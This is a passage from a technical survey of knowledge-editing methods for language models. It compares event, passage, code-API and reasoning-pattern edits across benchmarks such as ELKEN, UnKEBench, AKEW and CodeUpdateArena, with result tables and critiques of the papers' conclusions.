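| GPT-J, SERAC | 20.4% | 4.3% | 65.1% |
| GPT-J, in-context editing | 49.9% | 17.1% | 29.1% |
| GPT-4, SERAC | 31.4% | 9.7% | 80.6% |
| GPT-4, in-context editing | 73.5% | 39.0% | 56.9% |

Fine-tuning GPT-J on the text of the events barely helped it answer questions about them. In-context editing did far better, but even GPT-4 with it got every factual answer right for only 39.0% of events. This fell to 29.2% when the answers to the tendency questions also had to be right. These conditions were favourable, because the in-context method was always given the correct event instead of having to find it.

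In-context editing had low locality because the event was in the prompt even when the question was unrelated. Locality for factual questions also required an exact match with the unedited model's answer, so some of the loss may reflect only changes in wording. SERAC's relevance check protected unaffected answers, but it also seems to have left the event out for many questions that needed it.

Some of the errors come from questions whose correct answer is "unknown", which make up about 37% of the factual test questions. With the event in the prompt, GPT-J got 28.2% of these right, compared with 63.9% of the questions with a known answer. GPT-4 got 63.6% of the "unknown" questions right and 79.9% of the others. So models often keep an outdated answer when the new one is unknown.

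Models also had trouble combining the event with what they already knew. Questions like the one about Messi's league require background facts, such as that Inter Milan plays in Serie A. GPT-3.5 could recall 82.2% of these facts but answered only 23.3% of the questions correctly. It scored 76.0% on questions that needed no background knowledge.

### Can a benchmark score a probable consequence?

GPT-3.5 wrote the tendency questions, and human annotators checked the whole test set. With the event in its prompt, GPT-4 answered 89.3% of questions correctly in the multiple-choice version and got full marks on 73.0% in the free-text version, which a separate run of GPT-4 graded.

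These scores are hard to compare with the factual ones. A model choosing at random among the three options would get about a third right, and models may be able to answer some questions from common sense without knowing about the event. Fine-tuned GPT-J answered 41.3% of the multiple-choice questions correctly despite scoring 2.3% on facts. Peng and colleagues' main comparison doesn't include unedited models, so it is unclear how much of this score comes from the edit.

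It can also be unclear which predicted consequences count as correct. Higher ticket revenue is a sensible prediction after Messi joins Inter Milan, but the club's stadium might already be full. A test with one correct option can check whether the model predicts the most likely direction of change, but not whether its uncertainty is appropriate or the predicted size is reasonable.

### Breaking events into triples

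Peng and colleagues left out locate-then-edit methods because they considered them inapplicable to events. *Revisiting Parameter-Based Knowledge Editing in Large Language Models* (Ren, Song and colleagues, 2026) tested these methods by turning each ELKEN event into triples. It dropped the tendency questions because they depend on more than the event.

They prompt GPT-4o to extract independent triples that each express a complete fact. For every triple, GPT-4o writes a subject, a prompt and a short target. One worked example turns "Serena Williams announces her retirement from professional tennis" into the prompt "Serena Williams retires from" and the target "professional tennis". The editor then makes the edits one after another.

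Ren and colleagues compared these methods with Selective Contextual Reasoning (SCR), which stores the original text of the events, retrieves and filters what seems relevant to a question, and puts it in the prompt. The table shows the results for Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. Another language model, Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, judged whether each answer meant the same as the correct one. Locality here seems to be the share of unaffected questions answered correctly, which is why the unedited model doesn't score 100%.

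| Method | Portability, one event | Locality, one event | Portability, all events in sequence | Locality, all events in sequence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No edit | 7.1% | 56.7% | 7.1% | 56.7% |
| ROME | 17.4% | 23.4% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| AlphaEdit | 14.6% | 40.6% | 14.2% | 20.0% |
| SCR | 43.6% | 52.6% | 53.0% | 50.9% |

AlphaEdit's portability was low from the start and hardly changed as the number of events grew. Its locality fell by about 16 points after a single event and by about 37 after the whole sequence. SCR did much better on both measures.

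Ren and colleagues' results don't quite support their conclusion that AlphaEdit works well on single facts but deteriorates on events. On zsRE, the same model edited with AlphaEdit had a reliability of 69.5% after the full sequence, but its portability was only 8.6%, lower than on ELKEN. They report no reliability score for events, so the measure on which AlphaEdit did best can't be compared. The two datasets use different questions, but these results give no sign that AlphaEdit handles the consequences of an event worse than those of a triple.

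### The update or the extraction?

Ren and colleagues attribute the failure mainly to weight editing, which they say can't capture complex relationships between entities. But extracting facts from the events may have removed many of those relationships before the editing began. For Messi's transfer, their prompt would probably produce "Lionel Messi transfers to" with the target "Inter Milan". The prompt is designed to extract facts in the event, and the event description doesn't include Serie A or the captaincy.

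The omission matters because locate-then-edit methods act at the subject's key. The question "Who is the captain of Inter Miami?" doesn't contain Messi's name, so changing its answer reliably would take another edit with Inter Miami as its subject. In the Serena Williams example, by contrast, a model may already complete "Serena Williams retires from" with "professional tennis". The edit then changes very little, and the model may still describe her as an active player.

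SCR, by contrast, received the full text of the event. The comparison therefore changes both what information a method gets and where the method stores it. *EVEDIT* has the same problem, since its locate-then-edit methods received triples while its in-context method received descriptions.

Still, the extraction can't be the whole explanation, because ordinary fine-tuning used the full descriptions and failed in both *EVEDIT* and ELKEN. ROME also scored 0.0% on every measure for this model after the full sequence of zsRE edits, which needed no extraction, so its collapse isn't specific to events. With AlphaEdit, several triples about Messi can share one key, so each new triple about him competes with the previous ones.

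Self-Edit is the most useful comparison because it also changes the weights but gets much better results than fine-tuning on the descriptions. The main difference is that it trains on questions and answers about the event. This suggests that weights can store more of an event's consequences if the training data includes them explicitly. However, Liu and colleagues did not test whether the model retained unrelated facts.

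The most likely explanation is that extraction causes many of the missing consequences, while the weight updates cause most of the damage to unaffected answers. Three additions to Ren and colleagues' experiment would test this.

- Measure reliability on the extracted triples. If it is low, the weight update has failed even at the task it was designed for.
- Give SCR the extracted triples instead of the full events. If its portability falls close to AlphaEdit's, the extraction is mostly to blame.
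- Give AlphaEdit every triple that ELKEN's annotators marked as affected, including those about Inter Miami. This would no longer test whether the model can infer the consequences, but it would show whether the edited weights can hold them all.

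## Editing in a long passage of text

Turning an event into triples can discard part of it before editing starts. Unstructured editing uses the text itself, often a paragraph or more. One four-sentence test passage describes Marek Edelman, who took part in the Warsaw Ghetto Uprising, and falsely gives London as the city where he worked. It also mentions his activism and his job as a cardiologist.

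An editor can use such a passage in three ways. The first is to break it into triples, such as (Marek Edelman, worked in, London), and edit those. This allows the use of ROME or AlphaEdit, but it loses the connections between sentences, and the edits about Edelman interfere with one another because they share one key.

The second is to pair the whole text with one question, such as "Marek Edelman worked in the city of what?", and make the model answer with the full passage. This keeps every word, but the model may produce the new content only in response to that question.

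The third method is to continue ordinary training on the raw text. Nobody has to write a question or extract a fact. However, the model learns to predict "cardiologist" when it follows two sentences about Edelman's life, and a user who asks about his job won't supply those sentences.

### UnKEBench and AKEW

*Everything is Editable* (2024) introduced UnKEBench, a benchmark of 1,000 counterfactual texts. Each text has a main question, a paraphrase of that question and several questions about details. One text is about the organist Maurice Le Boucher. The main question is what his profession is and why he is sought after, and one of the detail questions is how long he has played.

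AKEW, which Wu and colleagues introduced in 2024, gives each update as a triple, as a paragraph, and as triples extracted automatically from the paragraph. Researchers most often use its 975 passages based on CounterFact, including the one about Edelman.

Most studies score answers with ROUGE-L, which finds the longest sequence of words that two texts share in the same order, allowing gaps. Precision is the length of this sequence divided by the length of the model's answer, recall is its length divided by the length of the reference answer, and F1 is the harmonic mean of the two. If the reference is "Over 20 years" and the model writes "He has played for over 20 years", recall is 3/3, precision is 3/7 and F1 is 60%. A correct answer can therefore score well below 100% because it is written as a full sentence.

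The other common measure, BERTScore, compares meanings using vectors, and it gives fairly high scores to wrong answers on the right topic. An unedited Llama 3 8B Instruct model scored 63.2 on UnKEBench's main questions with BERTScore but only 23.7 with ROUGE-L, so the scores below are ROUGE-L unless stated otherwise.

### One vector for a whole text

UnKE, the method that *Everything is Editable* proposes, takes the second approach. It changes a whole transformer layer, on the premise that the content is not held in one feed-forward matrix. Xiong, Tan and Chen (2025), in *Is Fine-Tuning an Effective Solution?*, applied it to layer 7 in two steps.

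1. A search of 25 gradient steps finds a change δ to the hidden state at the question's last token that makes the whole text likely:

 δ* = argmax log P(text | question; h ← h + δ)

2. Another 50 steps train all the weights in the layer, including those in the attention block, so that the layer produces this hidden state by itself. A small set of unrelated texts serves as an anchor to limit other changes.

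ROME can only use the key at one token. UnKE also changes how the layer combines information from the question's other tokens, which gives it more room to store a long target.

The entire answer has to follow from a single edited hidden state. For the first few words, this is much like an ordinary edit. By the hundredth word, the model is conditioning mostly on its own answer, and the edited state is one position among more than a hundred. This is probably why one key–value pair is often not enough for a long text.

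### Editing a text in blocks

AnyEdit, which Jiang and colleagues introduced in 2025, cuts the text into blocks and gives each its own change. Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *ManiEdit*, set out the procedure. The key for block j comes from the last token before the block begins, and the search for its change is

δⱼ* = argmax log P(block j | question, blocks 1 to j − 1; δ₁*, …, δⱼ₋₁* in place, hⱼ ← hⱼ + δⱼ)

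The earlier changes stay in place during each search, so every block starts from the state the model will be in when it reaches that block. After all the searches, the method writes the changes into the weights together. Xiong and colleagues used blocks of 40 tokens for Llama 3 and 50 for Qwen2.5.

This procedure optimises the first change for the first block alone, although that change remains active while the model generates the rest of the text. muKE, a 2025 method by Su and colleagues, nests the targets so that an early update also accounts for the text that follows. It also adapts the weights of the different parts of the loss.

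The table shows how well Llama 3 8B Instruct reproduced UnKEBench's texts after one edit, in Xiong and colleagues' experiments.

| Method | Main question | Paraphrased question |
|---|---|---|
| No edit | 23.7 | 23.5 |
| AlphaEdit | 26.8 | 25.9 |
| ROME | 45.2 | 42.4 |
| UnKE | 93.3 | 79.3 |
| AnyEdit | 99.5 | 77.6 |

The two specialised methods, UnKE and AnyEdit, both did far better than the methods designed for triples. Editing in blocks, as AnyEdit does, improved the answer to the main question by about six points but did not help with the paraphrase, so at UnKEBench's passage length one vector can already hold most of the text if the method can change a whole layer. On AKEW's harder paraphrases, AnyEdit scored 43.3 and UnKE 34.1.

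### Asking about one fact at a time

Few users want a model to recite a paragraph. *Uncovering Context Reliance in Unstructured Knowledge Editing* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) instead tested edited models on individual facts, such as how long Le Boucher had played the organ. The table gives F1 scores for Llama 3 8B Instruct. COIN is the paper's own method.

| What the editor used | Method | UnKEBench, detail questions | AKEW, sentence completions |
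|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | No edit | 17.5 | 17.6 |
| One question and the text | UnKE | 17.1 | 19.2 |
| One question and the text | AnyEdit | 13.6 | 19.7 |
| Triples | AlphaEdit | 31.6 | 34.7 |
| Raw text | LoRA | 23.7 | 46.6 |
| Raw text | Fine-tuning one layer | 36.0 | 51.8 |
| Raw text | COIN | 44.5 | 60.2 |

UnKE and AnyEdit, which can reproduce these texts almost word for word, did about as well as the unedited model. Zhou and colleagues suggest that these methods tie the content to the question used for the edit. Their code largely reproduced the high scores for reciting the text, so a faulty implementation is unlikely to explain the poor results.

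The result for triples overstates how well AlphaEdit would do in practice. The researchers made the triples from the test questions instead of extracting them from the text, so AlphaEdit received exactly the facts being tested. Real extraction would miss some of them.

Training on raw text did best, but even COIN's scores are moderate. Part of the shortfall comes from long answers. When asked for Kalevi Kull's date of birth, the fine-tuned model kept repeating a phrase from the passage, "According to his birth certificate", without giving the date.

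### Why facts late in a passage are harder to recall

AKEW orders its test prompts by where their answers appear in the passage. After training on raw text, models recalled facts near the beginning best and later facts much less well, with drops of up to 56.0% in ROUGE and 38.3% in BERTScore. This happened with LoRA, AdaLoRA (a variant that gives more capacity to the matrices that need it) and fine-tuning of one layer.

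Zhou and colleagues call the cause "context reliance". During training, the model predicts a late fact with all the earlier sentences in its context, so it comes to depend on them. One passage says that the actress Blanchette Brunoy began her career in the 1930s, but the fine-tuned model completed "Brunoy began her acting career in" with "the 1990s".

To test the explanation, they put the preceding part of the passage back before each question, making sure it did not contain the answer. The probability of the right answer, which had been low for facts late in the passage, recovered almost completely. This is good evidence that the model had learned those facts but couldn't recall them from the question alone. Clues in the restored text could account for some of the recovery, and testing an unedited model with the same text would show how much.

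Facts late in the passage still did much worse when training ran for 20 or 30 steps instead of 10. Among Qwen2.5 models from 0.5 to 14 billion parameters, the decline was steeper in the larger ones.

### What one training step does

Zhou and colleagues also give a theoretical argument, using a very simple transformer and a single training step. Suppose two earlier tokens receive almost all the attention when the model predicts the next word. One is relevant to the answer, such as "Brunoy", and the other happens to come from the surrounding text. The model mixes their representations and predicts from the mixture.

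A training step therefore strengthens the link between the answer and the mixture, which divides the new link between the two tokens. If the context token is missing later, only the relevant token's share of the link remains, while that token's old associations are as strong as before.

In the proof's numerical example, the two tokens receive equal attention, the relevant token's link to an old answer has strength 0.707, and the learning rate is 0.8. The model picks the answer with the higher score.

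| | Score of the new answer | Score of the old answer |
|---|---|---|
| Both tokens present | 0.80 | 0.50 |
| Context token missing | 0.57 | 0.71 |

The new answer scores higher than the old one when both tokens are present. Without the context token, the new answer's score falls and the old answer's rises enough that the old answer scores higher.

Zhou and colleagues conclude that context reliance is an inherent consequence of gradient descent. Their proof supports a weaker claim because it holds only for a chosen range of learning rates. In the same example with a learning rate of 1.1, the new answer would still score highest without the context token, at 0.78. The proof shows how context reliance can arise, but the evidence that it persists over many steps comes from the experiments.

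### Attempts to remove the dependence

Training on each sentence separately slightly improved recall of facts late in the passage but made recall of early facts much worse, and recall remained worse for late facts than for early ones. Zhou and colleagues attribute the poor results to lost connections between sentences. For example, "He also worked as a cardiologist" is of little use without the sentence that identifies "he".

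Training on several paraphrases of the passage also failed, lowering recall at every position. The researchers suggest that the paraphrases added noise, or that their unchanged content reinforced the dependence. Training on a few paraphrases is a much smaller change than training on many different documents about one claim.

COIN keeps the passage whole and adds two terms to the loss:

L = L_text + α L_align + β L_keep

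L_text is the ordinary loss for predicting each token of the passage. L_align makes the model's prediction from the last few tokens match its prediction from the whole preceding text:

L_align = average over positions t of KL( P(next token | all tokens up to t) ‖ P(next token | last k tokens up to t) )

KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how much one probability distribution differs from another and is zero when they are equal. For instruction-tuned models, k is 5. L_keep penalises weight changes that would alter the layer's output for ordinary keys, which the researchers sampled from Wikipedia.

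The decline from the first facts to the last was 41.8% with fine-tuning and 22.9% with COIN, a reduction of 45.2%. The paper's abstract gives the improvement in editing success as 23.6%, and its introduction gives it as 25.6%. Both figures are relative increases over fine-tuning on UnKEBench with Llama 3 8B Instruct. The abstract's figure is for F1, which rose from 36.0 to 44.5, and the introduction's is for precision, which rose from 31.5 to 39.6. On the version of Llama 3 without instruction tuning, F1 rose by only 3.8%.

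Zhou and colleagues attribute COIN's improvement to the model relying less on context, but their ablation on Llama 3 8B Instruct shows that this explains only part of it.

| Terms in the loss | AKEW, sentence completions | UnKEBench, detail questions |
|---|---|---|
| L_text | 51.8 | 36.0 |
| L_text and L_align | 58.6 | 39.2 |
| L_text and L_keep | 51.8 | 40.7 |
| All three | 60.2 | 44.5 |

On AKEW, almost all the improvement depends on alignment. On UnKEBench, L_keep contributes more when added alone, although it is meant to protect the model's other knowledge. It probably helps there by preserving the model's ability to answer questions briefly.

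With a short window, the model might also learn to predict "cardiologist" in the same sentence about somebody else. The five tokens "He also worked as a" don't identify Edelman, yet alignment trains the model to predict "cardiologist" from them alone. Tests of general ability are unlikely to detect this error, but a locality test with similar sentences about other people could.

### Fine-tuning with better settings

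Earlier studies had used fine-tuning as a weak baseline for editing passages. In the AnyEdit experiments, one version of fine-tuning scored 11.4 on UnKEBench's main questions with Llama 3, well below the unedited model. Xiong and colleagues suspected that poor settings explained the weak results, and varied four factors. The table shows the average of reliability, generalisation and locality on AKEW with Llama 3 8B Instruct.

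| Factor | Better setting | Alternative |
|---|---|---|
| Tokens that count in the loss | All tokens of the target: 71.3 | Only the final prediction token: 21.6 |
| Layers | One: 71.3 | All: 17.9 |
| Weights | Feed-forward: 71.3 | Attention: 70.2 |
| Chat template | With: 70.6 | Without: 56.3 |

The chat template is the fixed format that marks which text comes from the user and which from the model. The chat template row shows results for AdaLoRA, and the other rows show results for direct fine-tuning. The number of tokens in the loss and the number of layers edited greatly affected direct fine-tuning. A loss on one token can't teach the model a paragraph, and changing the feed-forward weights in every layer ruined the model. The choice between editing feed-forward and attention weights made little difference.

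Xiong and colleagues call the best combination FT-UKE. It trains the second feed-forward matrix of one layer so that the model produces the full text after the question. Models edited with either FT-UKE or AnyEdit reproduced the text almost perfectly when asked the original question. The next table compares the two methods on the other measures.

| Model and benchmark | Paraphrase, AnyEdit | Paraphrase, FT-UKE | Locality, AnyEdit | Locality, FT-UKE |
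|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3, UnKEBench | 77.6 | 97.1 | 60.2 | 50.0 |
| Llama 3, AKEW | 43.3 | 65.5 | 43.3 | 48.5 |
| Qwen2.5, UnKEBench | 51.3 | 97.0 | 53.1 | 41.4 |
| Qwen2.5, AKEW | 31.9 | 71.1 | 47.4 | 38.8 |

FT-UKE generalised much better to paraphrased questions in all four settings. Some of the gap on UnKEBench reflects a weak rerun of AnyEdit, but FT-UKE also beats the scores reported in AnyEdit's original paper, 85.8 for Llama 3 and 82.6 for Qwen2.5. It also did better with large batches. After 100 simultaneous edits to Llama 3, it averaged 61.6 over the three measures, compared with 47.1 for UnKE and 38.1 for AnyEdit.

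The exception is locality, where FT-UKE scored lower than AnyEdit in three of the four settings. The claim that fine-tuning beats the specialised methods is based on an average in which large gains on paraphrases outweigh these losses.

### Locality tests for passages

Xiong and colleagues detected this trade-off because they built new locality tests. Earlier work had checked passage edits with a few multiple-choice questions from MMLU, an exam covering many school and university subjects. When Xiong and colleagues repeated that check on Llama 3, none of the seven methods lowered the model's score by more than 1.7 percentage points.

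The UnKEBench-Loc and AKEW-Loc datasets contain 5,925 test items of three kinds: Wikipedia passages related to the edit but about different facts, random Wikipedia passages, and unrelated triples. The score measures how closely the edited model's output matches the unedited model's. Fine-tuning changed answers about related passages more than answers about random ones for both models on both benchmarks.

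The score measures overlap with the unedited model's output, which is often a long text, so a harmless change of wording lowers it. A score of 50 therefore doesn't mean that an edit destroyed half of the model's other knowledge. The tests are more sensitive than MMLU, but someone would have to check whether the changed answers are still correct to tell lost facts from new phrasing.

FT-UKE pairs each passage with one question, and the main tests repeat or paraphrase that question. Its success on them therefore doesn't show whether an edited model can answer questions about a single detail, such as Edelman's job. AnyEdit and UnKE failed on such questions in Zhou and colleagues' tests.

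### Using the facts separately and together

A real edit request might contain only an announcement and a vague label for it. Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Hybrid-Policy Self-Editing for Composable Unstructured Knowledge Editing*, imitate this by pairing each passage with a general instruction such as "introduce X". They then test the edited model on single facts and on combinations of facts from different passages. For example, in one passage Louis XV practised Christian Science, and in another Ibn Saud founded it. When asked who founded Louis XV's religion, the edited model should answer "Ibn Saud".

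Recalling facts was much easier than combining them. With the researchers' own version of COIN, Llama 3.1 8B Instruct correctly answered 75.7% of the single-fact questions in this second test but only 12.0% of the multi-step questions. Even 12.0% may overstate how well the model combines edits. Qwen2.5 edited with MEMIT correctly answered 6.0% of the multi-step questions despite recalling only 1.1% of the single facts, so some correct answers probably don't depend on the edits.

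COIN also recited whole passages on UnKEBench. When asked which artists the songwriter Elvin Penner had written for, the edited model gave the answer along with everything else about him. Its MMLU score was 35.0, compared with 67.6 for single-layer fine-tuning. The test used a reimplementation of COIN, so the original method might do less damage.

Their own method, hybrid-policy self-editing (HPSE), starts from the fact that a model can usually answer questions about a passage when the passage is in its prompt. The original model with the passage in view acts as a teacher for the edited model, which doesn't see it. The edited model writes an answer, and training moves its prediction at each token towards the teacher's:

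L = Σₜ KL( P_teacher(· | passage, prompt, y₍<t₎) ‖ P_edited(· | prompt, y₍<t₎) ) − λ log P_edited(passage | prompt)

Here y₍<t₎ is the part of the answer written so far. The last term is ordinary training on the passage, with λ set to 1.

A model that doesn't know the new facts may write about something else, and the teacher's corrections then have little to do with the edit. HPSE therefore lets the teacher supply the next token when the teacher is confident in its preferred token and gives it a much higher probability than the edited model does. The edited model continues from there. On UnKEBench, the rate of these interventions fell from 26.8% in the first round to 1.7% within three rounds.

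An ablation with LoRA on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct separates the parts. The first column of scores comes from a subset of UnKEBench.

| Training signal | Single facts from a passage | Multi-step questions |
|---|---|---|
| Passage only | 47.8 | 32.0 |
| Teacher only, no interventions | 56.6 | 33.3 |
| Teacher and passage, no interventions | 62.6 | 51.3 |
| Teacher with interventions | 67.1 | 52.0 |
| Teacher with interventions and passage (HPSE) | 62.5 | 54.7 |

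The teacher's corrections help little with multi-step questions unless the training answers include the new facts. Either the interventions or training on the passage can put them there, and using both adds only a few points. On single facts, adding passage training to the interventions lowered the score from 67.1 to 62.5, as one would expect if training on a fixed text makes facts depend on their context.

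The benefit for multi-step questions depends on the editing method. Averaged over four models, HPSE raised scores by 9.9 percentage points with LoRA and by 2.3 with single-layer fine-tuning. MMLU scores hardly changed, but Xiong and colleagues' results show that MMLU reveals little about damage to related knowledge.

Liu and colleagues also made edits in sequence. With LoRA on Qwen3-8B, HPSE's average score over single-fact and multi-step questions fell from 66.4% after one request to 10.4% after 50, which was still the best result in the comparison.

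### Hundreds of passages in a row

ManiEdit is designed for longer sequences. It keeps AnyEdit's block-by-block search but changes where the blocks end and how the update protects other knowledge.

AnyEdit cuts the text after a fixed number of tokens, so its keys fall wherever the count runs out. ManiEdit instead looks for tokens whose keys have a high leverage score:

leverage(k) = kᵀC⁻¹k

C is the covariance of ordinary keys, and the leverage score is the denominator in ROME's update. A key scores high when it points in directions that are rare among ordinary keys. Suppose that C has 4 and 1 on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere. The keys (2, 0) and (0, 2) are equally long, but their leverage scores are 1 and 4. Making the same change at the second key causes a quarter of the average squared change in ordinary outputs that it would cause at the first.

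When the researchers went back to fixed blocks in an ablation, ROUGE on paraphrased questions fell in all six settings, by 4.6 points on average. This suggests that unusual keys don't make an edit fragile, even though the work on RoSE found that C⁻¹ magnifies small differences in wording.

The second change reverses AlphaEdit's priorities. AlphaEdit excludes the directions that ordinary keys use and includes earlier edits in a least-squares trade-off. ManiEdit puts ordinary keys in the trade-off and excludes the directions of earlier edits:

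minimise ‖(W + ΔP)K − V‖² + λ‖ΔC^½‖²

K holds the new keys, and V holds the outputs they should produce. P removes the directions of all earlier edit keys, so adding ΔP to the weights would not change the outputs for those keys. The method adds Δ instead, so it protects earlier edits only approximately.

In *ManiEdit*, Liu and colleagues made 500 passage edits one after another and then asked the model about all of them. On UnKEBench with Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the main-question scores were 39.4 for ManiEdit, 31.7 for MOSE (a method for sequences of triple edits), 21.3 for FT-UKE, 15.9 for AnyEdit and 8.1 for UnKE. Across three benchmarks and two models, ManiEdit scored highest in 20 of 24 comparisons and MOSE in the other four.

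The model also kept its general abilities. Its accuracy on a sentiment test was 93.8% before the edits and 94.2% after 500, and its accuracy on two other language tests changed by about one point or less. With AnyEdit, accuracy on all three tests was close to zero after 100 edits. With MOSE, accuracy took longer to fall but was also close to zero by 500 edits.

The results for the passages themselves were worse. In Xiong and colleagues' experiments, the same Qwen model scored 25.9 on UnKEBench's main questions without any edit and 99.9 after a single edit with FT-UKE. The two studies differ in their samples and settings, but 39.4 is much closer to the unedited model's score than to the near-perfect score after one edit. Retrieving the original passage into the prompt, as SCR does for events, would be a useful comparison because it would show whether storing hundreds of passages in the weights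 has any advantage.

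## Changing procedures and patterns of reasoning

A model that can recite a set of instructions may still leave out a step when asked for help. A request to change how a model does something can mean three different things.

- **A fact that a procedure uses.** If Singapore stops requiring visas from Chinese visitors, a travel plan from Beijing no longer needs a visa application.
- **The steps themselves.** An example in *How2Everything* (Chang, Lo and colleagues, 2026) describes selling a share in an apartment, where the seller has to notify the co-owners and then wait 30 days. A new law might replace the wait with written refusals.
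- **A pattern of inference.** A model may know that a brain aneurysm shows up on a scan as bleeding or swelling, yet wrongly conclude that a patient without bleeding has no aneurysm.

Researchers have run editing experiments on facts used in procedures and on patterns of inference. For the steps themselves, the most useful evidence comes from models that write code, because running the code shows whether it works. (New mathematical or physical rules also change a calculation, but those tested so far fit into one line.)

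### Using an edited fact in instructions

In *SCEDIT*, Li, Zheng and colleagues (2025) edited facts and then asked "how" questions that depend on them. Their benchmark tests whether a model uses an edited fact in a procedure, but not whether the procedure itself can be edited.

The benchmark has 1,830 false edits from CounterFact and 1,762 real changes recorded on Wikipedia between January 2021 and February 2023. One edit changes the Panamera's manufacturer from Porsche to Ford, and the question is how to book maintenance for the car. GPT-4 wrote a plan that mentions Porsche, and the researchers cut it off just before that word. The edited model passes if it gives "Ford" a higher probability than "Porsche" as the next word. A similar test checks neighbouring facts that should stay the same.

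The edited models also wrote complete plans, which GPT-4 rated from 1 to 7 for agreement with the new fact. The table shows the results for Llama 3 8B on the CounterFact edits.

| Method | Edited fact | Fact within a plan | Neighbouring facts within a plan | Rating of complete plans |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No edit | 7.3% | 9.2% | 92.5% | 2.48 |
| Fine-tuning | 100.0% | 98.8% | 8.4% | 2.97 |
| ROME | 99.95% | 90.2% | 75.7% | 4.32 |
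| MEMIT | 98.6% | 58.9% | 92.1% | 3.67 |
| Fact in the prompt | 92.3% | 77.0% | 56.5% | 4.35 |

Fine-tuning scored almost perfectly on the cut-off plans because the model had overfit to the new object, which also ruined its answers about neighbouring facts. ROME did best overall, but its complete plans were still rated only 4.32 out of 7. Three human annotators' ratings of 400 plans correlated fairly well with GPT-4's (0.72).

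The cut-off plans make the task easier than it looks, because GPT-4 has already written everything up to the point where the old object would appear and the model only has to fill in a name. Filling in a name is enough to test the Panamera edit, since booking a service with Ford takes much the same steps as booking one with Porsche. In the Singapore example, the plan should no longer include the application step, and the cut-off test can't check this. Li and colleagues found only a weak correlation between results on the cut-off test and ratings of complete plans.

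### Updating a model that writes code

Programmers use a software library through its interface, or API, which consists of named functions and the arguments they take. Libraries change often, and a model trained on older code keeps writing calls that no longer work.

An early benchmark, *CodeUpdateArena* (2024), pairs invented interface changes with programming problems. One of its two simple baselines did much better than describing the change in the prompt, which was not the case in earlier work on facts about entities. Later benchmarks cover more editing methods and test more closely whether the model has adopted the change.

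Lin, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Don't Use a Cannon to Kill a Fly*, tested ten editors on real changes to eight Python libraries, such as PyTorch's replacement of `torch.svd()` with `torch.linalg.svd()`. The researchers kept only prompts for which the model wrote the outdated call in all three attempts. The table gives the share of completions from the 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-Coder that contained the new call, except in the last column, which gives the share of unrelated calls that stayed the same.

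| Method | Edited prompt | Same code, rewritten | Different code needing the same call | Unrelated calls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No edit | 2.7% | 5.1% | 2.6% | 99.3% |
| MEMIT | 6.5% | 6.7% | 4.8% | 91.4% |
| AlphaEdit | 7.1% | 6.7% | 5.8% | 85.2% |
| GRACE | 97.8% | 6.3% | 2.8% | 99.2% |
| AdaLoRA | 98.1% | 89.5% | 71.4% | 49.2% |
| AdaLoRA-L | 98.2% | 90.8% | 74.3% | 88.1% |
| ReplaceAPI | 97.8% | 84.4% | 97.2% | 99.2% |

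The four locate-then-edit methods in the study produced the new call in fewer than 10% of cases on all three models tested. Lin and colleagues attribute this to the lack of a subject. They used the code before the call as the key, but many different pieces of code can lead to the same call, and none identifies it the way "Eiffel Tower" identifies a particular tower.

AdaLoRA-L, the paper's own method, measures how strongly each layer's gradients respond to each new call. It then trains only the layers that matter for that call, leaving out those that matter for every call. This restored most of the unrelated calls that AdaLoRA had changed.

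ReplaceAPI scans the model's output for an outdated call, cuts the text there, inserts the new name and lets the model continue, without editing the model itself. This makes completion slower, and Lin and colleagues recommend AdaLoRA-L when the arguments have to be right as well as the name. Their results support this recommendation only for the edited prompt and rewritten versions of it, where the editor has already seen the target line. For different code, ReplaceAPI reproduced the developer's whole line slightly more often than AdaLoRA-L with all three models (22.8% against 21.4% for Qwen2.5-Coder).

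### Running the code

In *Understanding Robustness of Model Editing in Code LLMs*, Chhetri, Fereidouni and colleagues (2025) ran the models' programs, because a matching name doesn't show that a program works. They used a version of Python with 140 altered functions. For example, `max` returns both the largest number and its position, and `isinstance` takes its two arguments in reverse order. They tested seven editors on three code models of about 7 billion parameters, and counted a problem as solved if at least one of five attempts passed all the tests.

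After a single edit, the models solved between 23% and 69% of new problems involving the altered function. But a program can pass without using that function, for example by sorting a list to find its largest number. Chhetri and colleagues call this a workaround, and they separated workarounds from real adoption on problems where the unedited model had used the function. With fine-tuning, CodeLlama solved 40% of these problems, but only 17% by using the new interface correctly. With GRACE, the figures were 41% and 13%.

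On problems that can't be solved without the altered function, no method scored above 20% on any model, and MEMIT scored zero on all three. The unedited models scored between 40% and 80%. Every score on this set is a multiple of 10%, so it may contain as few as ten problems, and small differences between methods mean little, but the drop from the unedited models' scores is large and consistent.

Models that accumulated edits from ROME, MEMIT or PMET solved no problems, including those with unaltered functions. One model edited with PMET wrote "defdefdef" over and over. Python sometimes accepts this as a variable name, so the output could compile but failed when it ran.

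GRACE looked much more robust, solving 52% to 58% of problems involving altered functions after the accumulated edits. But in tests by Lin and colleagues, GRACE hardly ever applied an edit to new code, so it may have stayed stable by leaving the model's behaviour mostly unchanged, and many of the passes may have come from workarounds. Running an unedited model with the altered functions would show how many problems it can solve without learning the changes. The 100% baseline for unedited models on the main test set presumably comes from the original functions.

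*Conflict-Resolving and Sharpness-Aware Minimization for Generalized Knowledge Editing with Multiple Updates* (2026), which uses CodeUpdateArena, describes methods like MEMIT as "fundamentally inapplicable" to code. MEMIT can be applied to code, as in the two studies above, but it works badly there.

*When LLMs Lag Behind* (2026) uses two checks to test whether models can apply real interface changes described in the prompt. A language model first judges whether the program uses the new function, even if the arguments are wrong. The researchers then run the program with the exact library version that introduced the change. These checks would also suit edits to the weights, because they distinguish a model that still writes the old call from one that has learned the new function's name but not how to use it.

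### What counts as a pattern of reasoning

*Reforming the Mechanism* tries to edit how a model draws conclusions. In it, Lei, Wu and colleagues (2026) define a reasoning pattern as a set of premises and a goal, written with placeholders instead of real content. The aneurysm mistake has this pattern:

premise: if A, then B or C

goal: if not B, then not A

The goal doesn't follow, because A might have led to C, so the correct label is "N/A", meaning the premise neither proves nor disproves the goal. A, B and C can be replaced with "aneurysm", "bleeding" and "swelling" to give one instance of the pattern, or with "rain", "wet streets" and "full gutters" to give another.

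An edit uses one instance and its correct label. Generality is the model's accuracy on other instances of the same pattern, and locality is its accuracy on other patterns. With ordinary fine-tuning, a higher learning rate improved generality but reduced locality.

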